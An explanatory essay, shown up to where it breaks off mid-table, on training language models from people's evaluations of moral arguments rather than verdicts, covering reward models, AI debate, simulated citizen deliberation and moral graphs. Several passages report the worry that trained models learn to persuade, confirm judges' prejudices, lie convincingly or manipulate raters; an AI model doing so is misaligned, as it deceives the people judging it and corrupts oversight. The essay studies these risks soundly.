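# Training AI models on how people evaluate moral arguments rather than on their verdicts

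## Verdicts, reasons and the data a model can learn from

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a large body of writing. Their developers then train them further on human judgements of how they should behave. On moral questions, these are mostly verdict labels, which are final judgements such as "wrong" or "answer A is better than answer B", with no record of the reasons behind them. Some researchers want models to learn from how people weigh reasons, using material such as recorded deliberations and judged debates. People can weigh reasons badly, though, and depending largely on what the data record, a model trained on this material might learn good moral reasoning or only how to persuade.

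A man in a hospice with a few days to live asks the nurse one night whether he will be home by spring. She knows he will not, but if she says yes, he will probably sleep. May she say yes?

Many people would let her. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes experiments by its researcher Emma Levine in which most participants thought it ethical to lie to someone near death. They approved of lying more readily when the truth would hurt a lot and be of little use later. The mercy argument is that the truth would frighten the man, and he has no time left to do anything with it. The planning argument favours telling him, because he can choose how to spend his last few days only if he knows they are his last. Testoni, Wieser and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of Truth-Telling in Palliative Care and Its Effects among Nurses*, warn that unclear communication of a bad prognosis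 can disorient patients and relatives and jeopardise the planning of care. Nurses may also favour honesty for its own sake. Those interviewed for *How paediatric nurses frame the ethics of non-disclosure directives* gave it great weight, as nursing codes do.

### Labels on cases

The simplest way to teach a model about such cases is to show it many labeled examples and adjust it until its predictions match the labels. For the hospice case, the model would predict P(wrong | case), the probability that a rater calls the lie wrong. If 40 raters in 100 do so, the best possible prediction is 0.4. Once the model predicts 0.4, more labels on the same case cannot improve its prediction, and the training has not used either argument about the lie.

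Two older projects used the method on a large scale. Delphi, a system first released in 2021, learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. It matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 per cent of unseen examples (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*). The ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*).

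Missing reasons cause problems for both. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, points out that the system answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon. Reasons would make clear that the first answer is medical advice and the second a religious rule, but as bare labels they look much like each other and like moral judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues got clean labels by leaving out ambiguous dilemmas and discarding scenarios on which their workers disagreed. This filter would probably have removed the nurse's case, because it splits people, and reasons matter most in such cases.

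### From preferences to a reward model

Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to give each a consistent score. Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot for advice. Reply A helps her word the reassurance. Reply B advises her not to lie, and suggests asking the man what he would most like to do at home. A rater prefers B. The resulting record contains the nurse's question, the preferred reply and the rejected one.

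From many such records developers train a reward model, a model that predicts human ratings and whose output then serves as the score in training another model. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each reply y to a question x a hidden score r(x, y) and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(B preferred to A | x) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

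If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater chooses B is one half. It rises to about 73 per cent if B scores one point more than A, and to about 95 per cent if B leads by three points. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all the records. A choice that already had a high predicted probability adds little to this sum, while an improbable one adds a lot and pushes the preferred reply's score up relative to the rejected one's. The developers then tune the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

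Only the differences between scores matter. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A score of 4.2 therefore has no meaning alone, and it isn't a measure of moral quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and the reward model as a proxy.

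Most obviously, the formula leaves out the reason for the choice. One rater prefers reply B because the man could use his last days, another because a lie might get the hospice into trouble, and a third because B is better written. All three produce the same record. Given enough varied comparisons, a reward model may still learn which features of a reply go with approval, but it has to infer them from the pattern of choices.

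The formula also includes nothing about the person choosing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model, such as who the rater was or which standard the rater applied. They prove that ordinary preference training then ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. If 60 raters slightly prefer reply A and 40 think it betrays a dying man, A wins by the same margin as it would if those 40 had barely minded. A pool of nurses might give the opposite result, and no one could tell from the scores that the choice of raters was the cause.

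A third omission is circular preferences. A rater might prefer a gentle lie to the blunt truth because it is kinder, the blunt truth to an evasive reply because it is clearer, and the evasive reply to the lie because it is not a falsehood. No set of scores can reproduce that circle. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that n items have n(n − 1)/2 separate comparison probabilities but the formula has only n − 1 free parameters, so ten replies have 45 probabilities and nine parameters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such circles to different attributes deciding different comparisons, which is a fair description of a moral dilemma. Pukdee and colleagues show that when real choices do not fit the formula, training produces the closest approximation that does.

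### Four records of one dilemma

The hospice case could yield much more than a verdict. The table sets out four kinds of record, with an invented entry for each.

| Record | Entry for the hospice case | What a model would learn to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Acceptable" | P(wrong ∣ case) |
| Rating of an argument | The planning argument gets 6 out of 7 for how well it supports its conclusion | The expected rating, given case, argument and prior view |
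| Choice between two arguments | The planning argument beats the mercy argument | P(planning beats mercy ∣ case, question put to the rater) |
| Discussion | A woman starts at "acceptable", hears the planning argument, objects, concedes a point and ends at "wrong" | P(accepts ∣ case, argument, prior view), and her view at each later stage |

A rating like this is an argument evaluation, meaning a judgement of how well an argument supports its conclusion, whether or not the rater agrees with that conclusion. The model should be given the rater's prior view when it predicts the rating, because people who already oppose the lie may well rate the planning argument highly just because they agree with its conclusion. A model trained without the prior view will confuse the strength of an argument with the number of people who already agreed with its conclusion.

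ETHICS already contains a simple version of this record. For one part of the dataset, workers wrote requests together with reasonable and unreasonable excuses for refusing them. If the request is to walk a dog, a reasonable excuse might be that it had a walk half an hour ago, and an unreasonable one that the neighbours don't walk theirs. Each excuse's label is still a verdict, but it judges a reason, and the model learns to predict it as P(reasonable | request, excuse).

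When people choose between arguments, the wording of the question matters a great deal. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses an existing collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. Crowdworkers compared them in 13,952 pairs and judged separately which argument was better logically, rhetorically and dialectically. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) defines these terms. An argument is logically cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. It is rhetorically effective if it persuades its audience, and dialectically reasonable if it helps to settle the issue in a way the audience can accept. The mercy argument could easily be judged more effective but less cogent than the argument it is compared with, because its premise that the man can do nothing with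 the truth may be false.

The collection's scores also come from applying Bradley–Terry to crowdworkers' choices, and Ocampo and colleagues applied it to language models' choices between the same arguments. The formula discards the same information here as it does for choices between replies, including who chose and why. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so the collection cannot show how often a second person would have agreed.

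A recorded discussion, or deliberation trace, is the richest of these records and the hardest to interpret. It shows what a person heard, said and conceded before deciding. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives one reason to collect it: direct questions of the form "A or B?" mostly collect fast, intuitive judgement, whereas "A or B in light of argument S?" also draws on slower thought. The woman's final "wrong" may therefore be closer to a considered judgement, the one a person holds after information, argument and time to think. But she may have given way because the planning argument was good, because everyone else in the room opposed the lie, or because it was late, and a transcript alone seldom shows which.

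### Judging, being moved and citing

Discussions of "learning from reasons" tend not to distinguish between judging an argument sound, being moved by it, and citing it afterwards. The woman could do any one of these without the others. She could accept that the planning argument is sound and still back the lie because she thinks mercy matters more in this case. Or she could stop supporting the lie after hearing a speech that she would admit, on reflection, was a poor argument.

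Each has to be measured differently. To find out whether people judge an argument sound, a researcher needs to ask how well its reasons support its conclusion, and to word the question so that it isn't mistaken for asking whether they agree. To find out whether an argument moved someone, a researcher needs the person's view before and after, and ideally a comparison group that never heard the argument. Asking which of two arguments is more persuasive measures only a belief about persuasion. The difference matters in training too, because a model rewarded for moving people will learn whatever moves them, sound or not. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises this worry about AI debates, where a judge's biases could lead them to reward convincing but wrong arguments.

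Citing an argument is the easiest of the three to record but the least reliable evidence of what someone was thinking. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey on moral questions and used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. Of the participants, 69 per cent missed at least one of two reversals, and many went on to argue coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. The reasons they gave had not produced their original answer. A principle can also shape people's judgements without their citing it. In *Testing Three Principles of Harm*, people generally explained their judgements by appealing to the principles that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions and that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. They generally did not appeal to a third principle that also guided their judgements,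 that harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.

This matters for the easiest way to improve verdict data, which is to collect a stated reason with each choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds rationales to pairwise preferences for tasks in which a system acts over many steps. In a related experiment, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had three annotators compare the resulting behaviour blind. Adding reasons to the preferences raised the share of comparisons won from about 33 to 65 per cent in one setting. However, preferences combined with a regularisation term, a penalty that restrains the learned reward, did about as well as the full method (68 against 67 per cent). The reasons helped, but a better-behaved reward model might have done as well without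 them. Neither paper tested a moral task.

Sometimes the reasons do not come from the person who chose. In *RationalRewards* (2026), a project on judging generated images, one model receives the human preference as a hint and writes a justification for it, and a second model learns from the result. The justification may describe the images accurately, but it was written after the verdict and not by the person who gave it. A model trained this way on the hospice case would learn how to defend "acceptable" without any evidence of how anyone reached that verdict.

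### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

A developer who has chosen a record must also choose what to reward. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final answer. Advice against the lie gets the same score whether the model's reasoning addresses what the man could do with the truth or repeats a slogan about honesty. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. A grader would mark separately whether the reasoning mentions that the man still has days to plan and whether it weighs his fear against that.

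The distinction is easier to apply in mathematics, where a step either follows or does not. In ethics, somebody has to decide what a good step is. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, moral philosophy experts did this by writing 23,018 grading criteria for 1,000 scenarios.

Two raters can both answer "acceptable" even if one thinks the planning argument is strong and the other thinks it is worthless. Their ratings of the argument would show this difference, so records of how people evaluate arguments contain more information about the raters than verdicts do. The narrower question to test is which of these records, if any, contain information about good moral reasoning that verdicts lack.

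## What has been proposed: recorded deliberation, judged debates and maps of values

Researchers have published three detailed plans for training models on moral reasoning. In one, people judge debates between AI systems. In another, a model learns to imitate citizens as they deliberate. In the most recent, people say which values are wiser than others, and researchers turn their answers into a map that a model could follow.

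### Debates with a human judge

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, calls for social scientists to join AI safety research. They argue that only experiments can show how well people answer questions about their values. People may answer less accurately when asked directly than when the question includes an argument, partly because they lack specialist knowledge and tend to favour their own group. With the argument included, a model would learn the probability that people prefer one answer to another given both the question and the argument, instead of the question alone.

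Whoever chooses S can steer the answer, because a rater who reads only the mercy argument will probably be readier to approve the nurse's lie than one who reads only the planning argument. In debate, two competing AI systems choose the arguments. They give different answers to a question and take turns arguing, and a human judge reads the transcript and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. If J(t) is the probability that the judge picks the first system after reading transcript t, training pushes the first system to raise J(t) and the second to lower it. The judge still gives a single verdict, but on a whole exchange of arguments. Over many debates, the systems learn which arguments the judge accepts and which replies defeat them.

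Irving and Askell give the example of two systems advising someone on a holiday, one recommending Alaska and the other Bali. Alaska's advocate objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bali's advocate replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and Alaska's advocate has no answer. The exchange leaves out the heat, the cost and many other considerations. But if both systems are good at predicting which points will win, the judge can assume that none of these would have won the debate for Alaska, since its advocate would have raised it. In a debate about the hospice, the mercy side might claim that the man can do nothing with the truth, and the planning side might reply that he could still telephone his brother.

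Irving and Askell hope that the best way to win such a game is to give true and useful answers. For moral questions, they therefore define the right answer as the one a person would give with access to all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding their own biases. They call this reflective equilibrium. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the term well known, used it more specifically for a state in which a person's principles and judgements about cases fit together because the person has revised each in light of the other.

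Nobody has unlimited time or knowledge, so no dataset can contain the answers that Irving and Askell want. The closest thing a researcher can record is a considered judgement, such as a person's view after an afternoon of discussion. Irving and Askell also expect people to go on disagreeing even at reflective equilibrium. They suggest that an AI facing such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. Waiting would not help the nurse much, because a man who asks whether he will be home by spring and gets no reply will probably infer that he won't.

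### How good the judge has to be

The main objection to debate is that the systems learn to win, and a bad argument can win. Irving and Askell respond that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. Debate should improve the decisions of judges who will drop a prejudice once they see it, because the honest side gains by pointing it out. It should worsen the decisions of judges who like to hear their prejudices confirmed, because the systems will learn to confirm them. There may therefore be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm.

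Condorcet's jury theorem, which the essay mentions in passing, has a threshold of this kind for majority votes. If 101 people vote independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time when each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about 2 per cent of the time when each has a 40 per cent chance. Irving and Askell acknowledge that the threshold for debate is only an intuition. There could be a very wide range of middling judges for whom debate does little good or harm. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that a judge who is good enough for questions about holidays is not good enough for questions about hospices.

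They propose to find out by experiment, with people playing the debaters as well as the judge. They measure success by whether the winning strategy is honest, so the experimenters must know the right answer and the judge must not. In one early game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew to support their claims and, at the end, one pixel revealed by each side. The honest debater usually won. In a debate about theoretical computer science, however, the lay judge believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did not realise it. Irving and Askell ran another debate in which the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. These were a few informal games, and the honest side may have won partly because people are not very good at lying,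 which a trained system might do much better.

Ethics is harder to test, because the experimenters do not know the right answer either. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests a partial solution, based on an earlier experiment in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 CVs under names typical of white or African American people. The name changed an applicant's chance of a reply. A debate experiment could measure whether hearing arguments reduces that effect. The experimenters would not need to know who deserved the job, only that the name should not matter. Researchers could similarly test the hospice case by changing the man's religion or nationality. They would detect only the biases they had thought to look for, but the results would be evidence about moral judgement that does not depend on anyone's verdict about the lie.

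If ordinary people turn out to be below the threshold, developers could look for better judges. Irving and Askell hope to find "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who consistently beat many professionals at predicting world events. They would identify them by comparing a judge's decisions with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of experts. That seems sensible for factual questions, but on moral questions each of these comparisons would favour people with particular moral views, so the choice of comparison would partly decide what the model learns.

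The work could also require tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. When OpenAI published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, it said it was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. People had to stand in for AI systems, which at the time could not debate in ordinary language. Language models now can, and later experiments have tested how well people and other models judge their debates.

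### Simulated citizens

Debate rewards a model for arguments that win. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggests that a model should instead learn how a group of people reaches a decision. Technology companies mostly decide by themselves how their chatbots respond on contested subjects. A mini-public, a small and roughly representative group of citizens who learn about an issue and discuss it, could decide instead. But each one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a chatbot faces millions of such questions. Leike would therefore record some real deliberations and simulate the rest, in four steps:

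1. Collect questions that turn on values, such as how a chatbot should respond on a politically sensitive subject.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and record what they say and decide. AI assistants answer factual questions and write a neutral briefing. Each participant also writes a page or two about their upbringing, politics, moral convictions and formative experiences.
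3. Fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant, given what that person wrote about their background.
4. Put a new question to several copies of the model, each with a different background, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions.

The copies could talk until they reach a compromise, or they could vote. One option is quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits from a fixed budget. People can put more votes behind the issues they care about most, but each extra vote on an issue uses more credits than the last. This would capture how strongly people object to the nurse's lie, information that ordinary preference training loses. In real life people might buy and sell their votes, but developers can prevent simulated participants from doing so.

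Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT reply that lets a user object to it. Pressing it would start a discussion among a simulated mini-public, which the user could read or join. If the group disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then into training. Real people would still make important decisions.

Leike gives three ways to measure whether the imitation works. The easiest is validation loss, the average of −log P(next word | question, discussion so far, background) over recordings the model has not seen. Leike expects it to be uninformative because it mostly measures choice of words. "I would tell him" and "I would not tell him" differ by only one word in a transcript of perhaps thousands of words, so a model could get a participant's whole position wrong with almost no increase in the loss.

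A better measure is to ask the participants how well the model represents their values and their way of deliberating. They would notice the missing "not". But this measure might also reward flattery, since people may prefer an imitation that argues better than they did.

Leike considers comparing the decisions of simulated mini-publics with those of real ones to be the measure closest to the real goal, and the most expensive. But even a perfect match might show little about reasoning. If 70 people in 100 oppose the lie both before and after the discussion, a model that ignores the discussion and counts opening views will match the result exactly. The useful test cases are therefore those in which people changed their minds.

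The comparison also assumes that real groups would agree with each other. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* discusses this problem for DeliberationBench, a benchmark that compares language models' influence on people's opinions with the opinion changes in real deliberative polls. Its makers do not want developers to train models to match the polls, partly because the benchmark depends on the assumption that a different random sample of the public would have changed its mind in much the same way.

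### The difficulty of simulating a change of mind

Leike admits that simulating people changing their minds is technically hard. The language models of 2023 could take in new information during a conversation, but not as deeply as a person working through a difficult subject. This is the most serious drawback for a plan to teach models how people weigh reasons, because if the simulated participants never change their minds, the deliberation only records their initial views. A page about a participant's life is a good guide to those views, but a much poorer guide to which arguments would change them.

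Developers could make the simulated participants more thoughtful by giving them more knowledge or more willingness to compromise, and the participants might then reach better decisions. But education tends to change people's values, as Leike points out, and a participant who compromises more readily than the original person is a less faithful copy. At some point the model represents what its developers believe a better public would think rather than what the public thinks.

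Leike lists other drawbacks. Language models hold harmful stereotypes, which could distort a simulated participant. The method of combining views may decide the outcome. No one is clearly to blame for a bad decision, most people never take part, and few would understand the technology. A democratic process can also produce an absurd result, such as Boaty McBoatface, which won a public online poll to name a British research ship.

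*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that the plan could tie the whole future to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people in 2025. It also asks whether companies would accept a jury's unwelcome decisions or handpick a jury to get the results they wanted. Leike's partial answer to both points is that developers can record new deliberations as society changes and rerun a simulation with different participants to see how much the result depends on who took part. These checks would not help if the company running them did not want to know what they showed. *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the broader criticism that deliberation among randomly chosen citizens is only one part of a healthy democracy.

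The plan had a forerunner at DeepMind. By Leike's account, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, collected the preferences of different demographic groups, trained a language model on them and combined the results in several ways. Later researchers have tested simulated deliberation directly. OpenAI has also introduced a method called deliberative alignment, which uses an AI's deliberation rather than recordings of people. According to *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a model reasons about difficult prompts in light of a written specification of how it should behave, a second model selects the best reasoning, and the final model trains on the selection. The method therefore does not test whether models can learn from how people deliberate.

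### What people would want if they knew more

Leike presents simulated deliberation as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, a goal that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for an extremely advanced AI. Yudkowsky writes in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* that the AI would do what existing people would want if they had all its knowledge and speed of thought, could consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would do so only to the extent that most people would then want the same things.

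This last condition is the biggest difference from Irving and Askell's version of reflective equilibrium, which describes one person's ideal judgement. Suppose everyone considered every argument about the nurse, and half still approved of the lie. Each person would have reached reflective equilibrium, but there would be no coherent extrapolated volition about the lie for an AI to follow.

The case for such a remote target is that present values may be badly wrong. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines that the Ancient Greeks, who kept slaves, had built a powerful AI and had to decide what it should pursue. If they had given it their own values, later generations would have had to live with those values, so the Greeks would have done better to leave room for changing their minds.

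Leike's plan aims to represent people's current values, so developers would have to wait for real people to change their views and then record them again. Moral progress would be slow, but each new recording would show what people had actually come to think. A system that predicted the views people would hold if they were improved could be wrong without anyone being able to tell, because those improved people do not exist.

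### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that coherent extrapolated volition treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI must guess. They would rather have people state what they care about and judge which values improve on others. From these judgements they build a moral graph, a network in which an arrow from one value to another means that people consider the second wiser in a particular context.

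A word like "honesty" is too vague for this, because two people who both value honesty may look for different things. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy reflects a value. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed each participant and wrote a "values card" summarising what they paid attention to. In the hospice case, one card might list signs that the man is frightened, and another the things he still wants to finish.

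GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count someone as wiser if the new value makes the old one unnecessary in that context, because it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. A hospice story might describe a nurse who used to comfort patients with hopeful lies and has learned to ask first how much they want to know. If a majority of participants thought she had become wiser, the graph would gain an arrow from the first value to the second. In the actual study, participants agreed that a parent grows wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity, but they did not rank curiosity above or below a healthy family environment.

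These answers are closer to argument evaluations than verdict labels are, because participants judge a step in someone's moral learning and not an act. To find the wisest values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. A value earns a high score when arrows lead to it from values that themselves have high scores:

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/out(u)

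The sum covers every value u with an arrow to v. Here out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, N is the number of values, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose one participant considers A wiser than B, and another considers D wiser than A. A and D have one vote each, but PageRank gives B, A and D about 18, 34 and 47 per cent of the total score, because the vote for A also raises D's score.

The method assumes that endorsements pass along a chain of values. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an earlier account of the project, defends this with an example. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice's vote can reasonably count towards Carla's value too. But Alice may think Betty's value is wiser without trusting Betty's opinion of Carla's. The institute would let developers limit how far a vote can pass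 along the arrows.

### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and one about the weapons used by the January 6th rioters. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to where they started.

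About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process. When the researchers showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89 per cent thought their value was fairly placed. About 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. The process scored higher on all the relevant survey questions than two comparison exercises, with 300 people each, in which participants voted on one another's short statements.

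The researchers also found some evidence that values carry over to new questions. Participants were about as likely to choose a card written for a different question (38.3 per cent) as one written for their own (38.2 per cent). To see whether the graph identifies relevant experience, the researchers looked at 60 interviews in which people said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. This result is promising but covers only one value on one question.

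The trial's coherent graph is not very surprising. Participants said how ChatGPT should advise a girl who is considering an abortion, and people who disagree completely about abortion can agree that an adviser should listen to her. Meaning Alignment Institute says the process should not settle questions in which one group must win and another must lose, and abortion law is arguably one of them.

An interview in the paper's appendix also suggests that the cards can hide disagreement. A Christian participant began by calling abortion murder. The chatbot produced a card advising ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs, and she objected that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, even though the project aims to build shared guidance for a model. She accepted the card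 "only with fellow Christians", and the interview ends without a revised card.

The stories are a more serious weakness. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants were judging stories written to convince them. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a good story might sway people and that the model's biases could affect the process. Researchers could test this directly by writing an equally good story for the opposite move, from asking patients what they want to know back to comforting them with lies. If participants found that nurse wiser too, the arrows would reflect how well GPT-4 tells stories.

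### From the graph to a trained model

The 2024 paper leaves training to later work but suggests how to do it. A model could write replies to the same question based on different values, and the replies would be ranked by the position of their values in the graph. This would produce pairs of preferred and rejected replies, as in ordinary preference data. The graph would also keep a public record of why one reply ranks above another, which comparisons alone lack. But the reward model would be trained only on the pairs and would have to infer the reasons, as it does now. Meaning Alignment Institute describes an alternative that uses the values directly. For each question, a system would find the relevant part of the graph, select the wisest values there and score how well a reply put them into practice.

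A model could exploit either version. A reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the study's online announcement, warned that a model trained hard to produce text that people rate highly on particular values would have an incentive to manipulate those people. In the paper's demonstration, GPT-4 only received suitable values cards as instructions. The reader thought this worked because the model stayed close to ordinary human writing and pursued the values only mildly. When the paper appeared, Klingefjord and colleagues were fine-tuning a model on a larger graph and did not yet know whether people would prefer to use it.

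## Theoretical arguments for and against learning from reasons

Debates, simulated citizens and moral graphs all cost far more than verdict labels. The main argument for this expense is that verdicts alone don't establish which moral rule people are following. The main argument against it is that people can't put into words everything they know about right and wrong.

### Two rules that fit the same verdicts

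Suppose that in a model's training cases every wrong act both harms someone and breaks a promise, and every acceptable act does neither. In one case, a childminder who promised to stay leaves a toddler alone in the house. In another, a man who promised to collect his neighbour's insulin spends the afternoon in the pub. The rules "harming someone is wrong" and "breaking a promise is wrong" both fit all the labels.

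The rules differ on new cases. In one, a woman promises her dying brother that she will scatter his ashes at sea, then puts them in the bin, and nobody finds out. In another, a stranger shoves a passenger off a bus. Only the shove is wrong under the harm rule, and only the broken promise is wrong under the promise rule.

More labels of the same kind would not help. The usual measure of how far evidence favours one hypothesis over another is the likelihood ratio:

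P(evidence | promise rule) / P(evidence | harm rule)

Both rules predict every training label equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for each label and is still 1 after a million labels. The model will give some answer about the ashes, but the labels don't determine which one.

In a stronger version of this problem, two moral theories can agree on every verdict and still disagree about why acts are right or wrong. Dietrich and List (2017) point this out in *What Matters and How it Matters*, and their examples include Derek Parfit's argument that the best versions of three rival traditions recommend largely the same acts. Baumann, in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, compares this to science, where two theories can fit all the evidence. The problem would remain even if people's judgements were clear and everyone agreed about every case.

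Some philosophers think little is at stake when theories agree on every possible case, and for a developer that seems reasonable. Two models that agreed this completely would give the nurse in the hospice the same advice and differ only in their explanations. Critics also call some of the rival theories gimmicks, built to copy another theory's verdicts, a charge that *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* discusses at length. Neither point resolves the example of the ashes, because training covers a limited set of cases, and two ordinary rules can agree on all of them and disagree on the next one.

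### What a stated reason is worth

Now suppose a rater adds the reason "because he had promised", which someone who follows the promise rule would give 80 per cent of the time and someone who follows the harm rule would give 20 per cent of the time. The ratio is 4 to 1, so a developer who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should now give the promise rule an 80 per cent chance. Three independent reports of the same reason raise the ratio to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, and the chance to over 98 per cent.

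This works only if the rule people follow affects the reason they give. People sometimes make up their reasons afterwards, and they may then mention the promise equally often whichever rule they followed, which would return the ratio to 1. If half the raters make up their reasons, choosing between harm and promises at random, the promise reason is 65 per cent likely under one rule and 35 per cent likely under the other. Three reports then give a ratio of about 6 to 1 instead of 64 to 1.

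The reports must also be independent. If all three raters are repeating the stock phrase "a promise is a promise", the second and third add nothing, and the ratio stays at 4 to 1 at best. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses a formula that shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If K judges each have an error rate ε, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is:

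ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Averaging 100 uncorrelated judges cuts the variance to a hundredth of a single judge's. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging only halves the variance, so the 100 judges are worth about two independent ones. In the study's tests, the best panel of three models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, against 89.55 per cent for the best single model. Raters' judgments could also be correlated if they grew up with the same sayings or ask the same chatbot for help with their answers.

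A sceptic could reply that the developer should ask people for their verdict on the ashes. If followers of the promise rule call the act wrong 95 per cent of the time and followers of the harm rule only 5 per cent, one verdict favours one rule over the other by 19 to 1, which is stronger evidence than two stated reasons. This works when the developer already knows which rules the data fail to distinguish. Often nobody knows, and ten features that might matter, each present or absent, can occur in 1,024 combinations. Stated reasons may therefore be most useful for showing which verdicts to collect next.

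Experiments outside ethics suggest that explanations can settle this kind of ambiguity. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained software agents to pick the odd one out of several objects in a simulated room. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to go by colour, the easiest feature. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning only one feature chose by that feature more than 85 per cent of the time. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reproduced the effect in agents that learned from an expert's behaviour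 without acting themselves, which is closer to how language models learn from text.

Software wrote these explanations and named the same feature every time, which human raters would not do. The rewards also gave no more support to the named feature than to the other two. The agents followed the explanation anyway, so they would presumably have followed a misleading one too. If people cite promises out of habit when they are bothered by harm, a model could learn the wrong rule and apply it consistently.

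### When reasons and verdicts disagree

A model learns from many people, and combining their reasons causes a problem that legal scholars noticed first. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, take an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant's behaviour would have broken such a contract. A majority accepts each point, but two of the three judges find the defendant not liable.

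The same thing can happen in the hospice. Suppose three people agree that the nurse should tell the man the truth if and only if he could still use it and could bear to hear it.

| | Could he use the truth? | Could he bear it? | Should she tell him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

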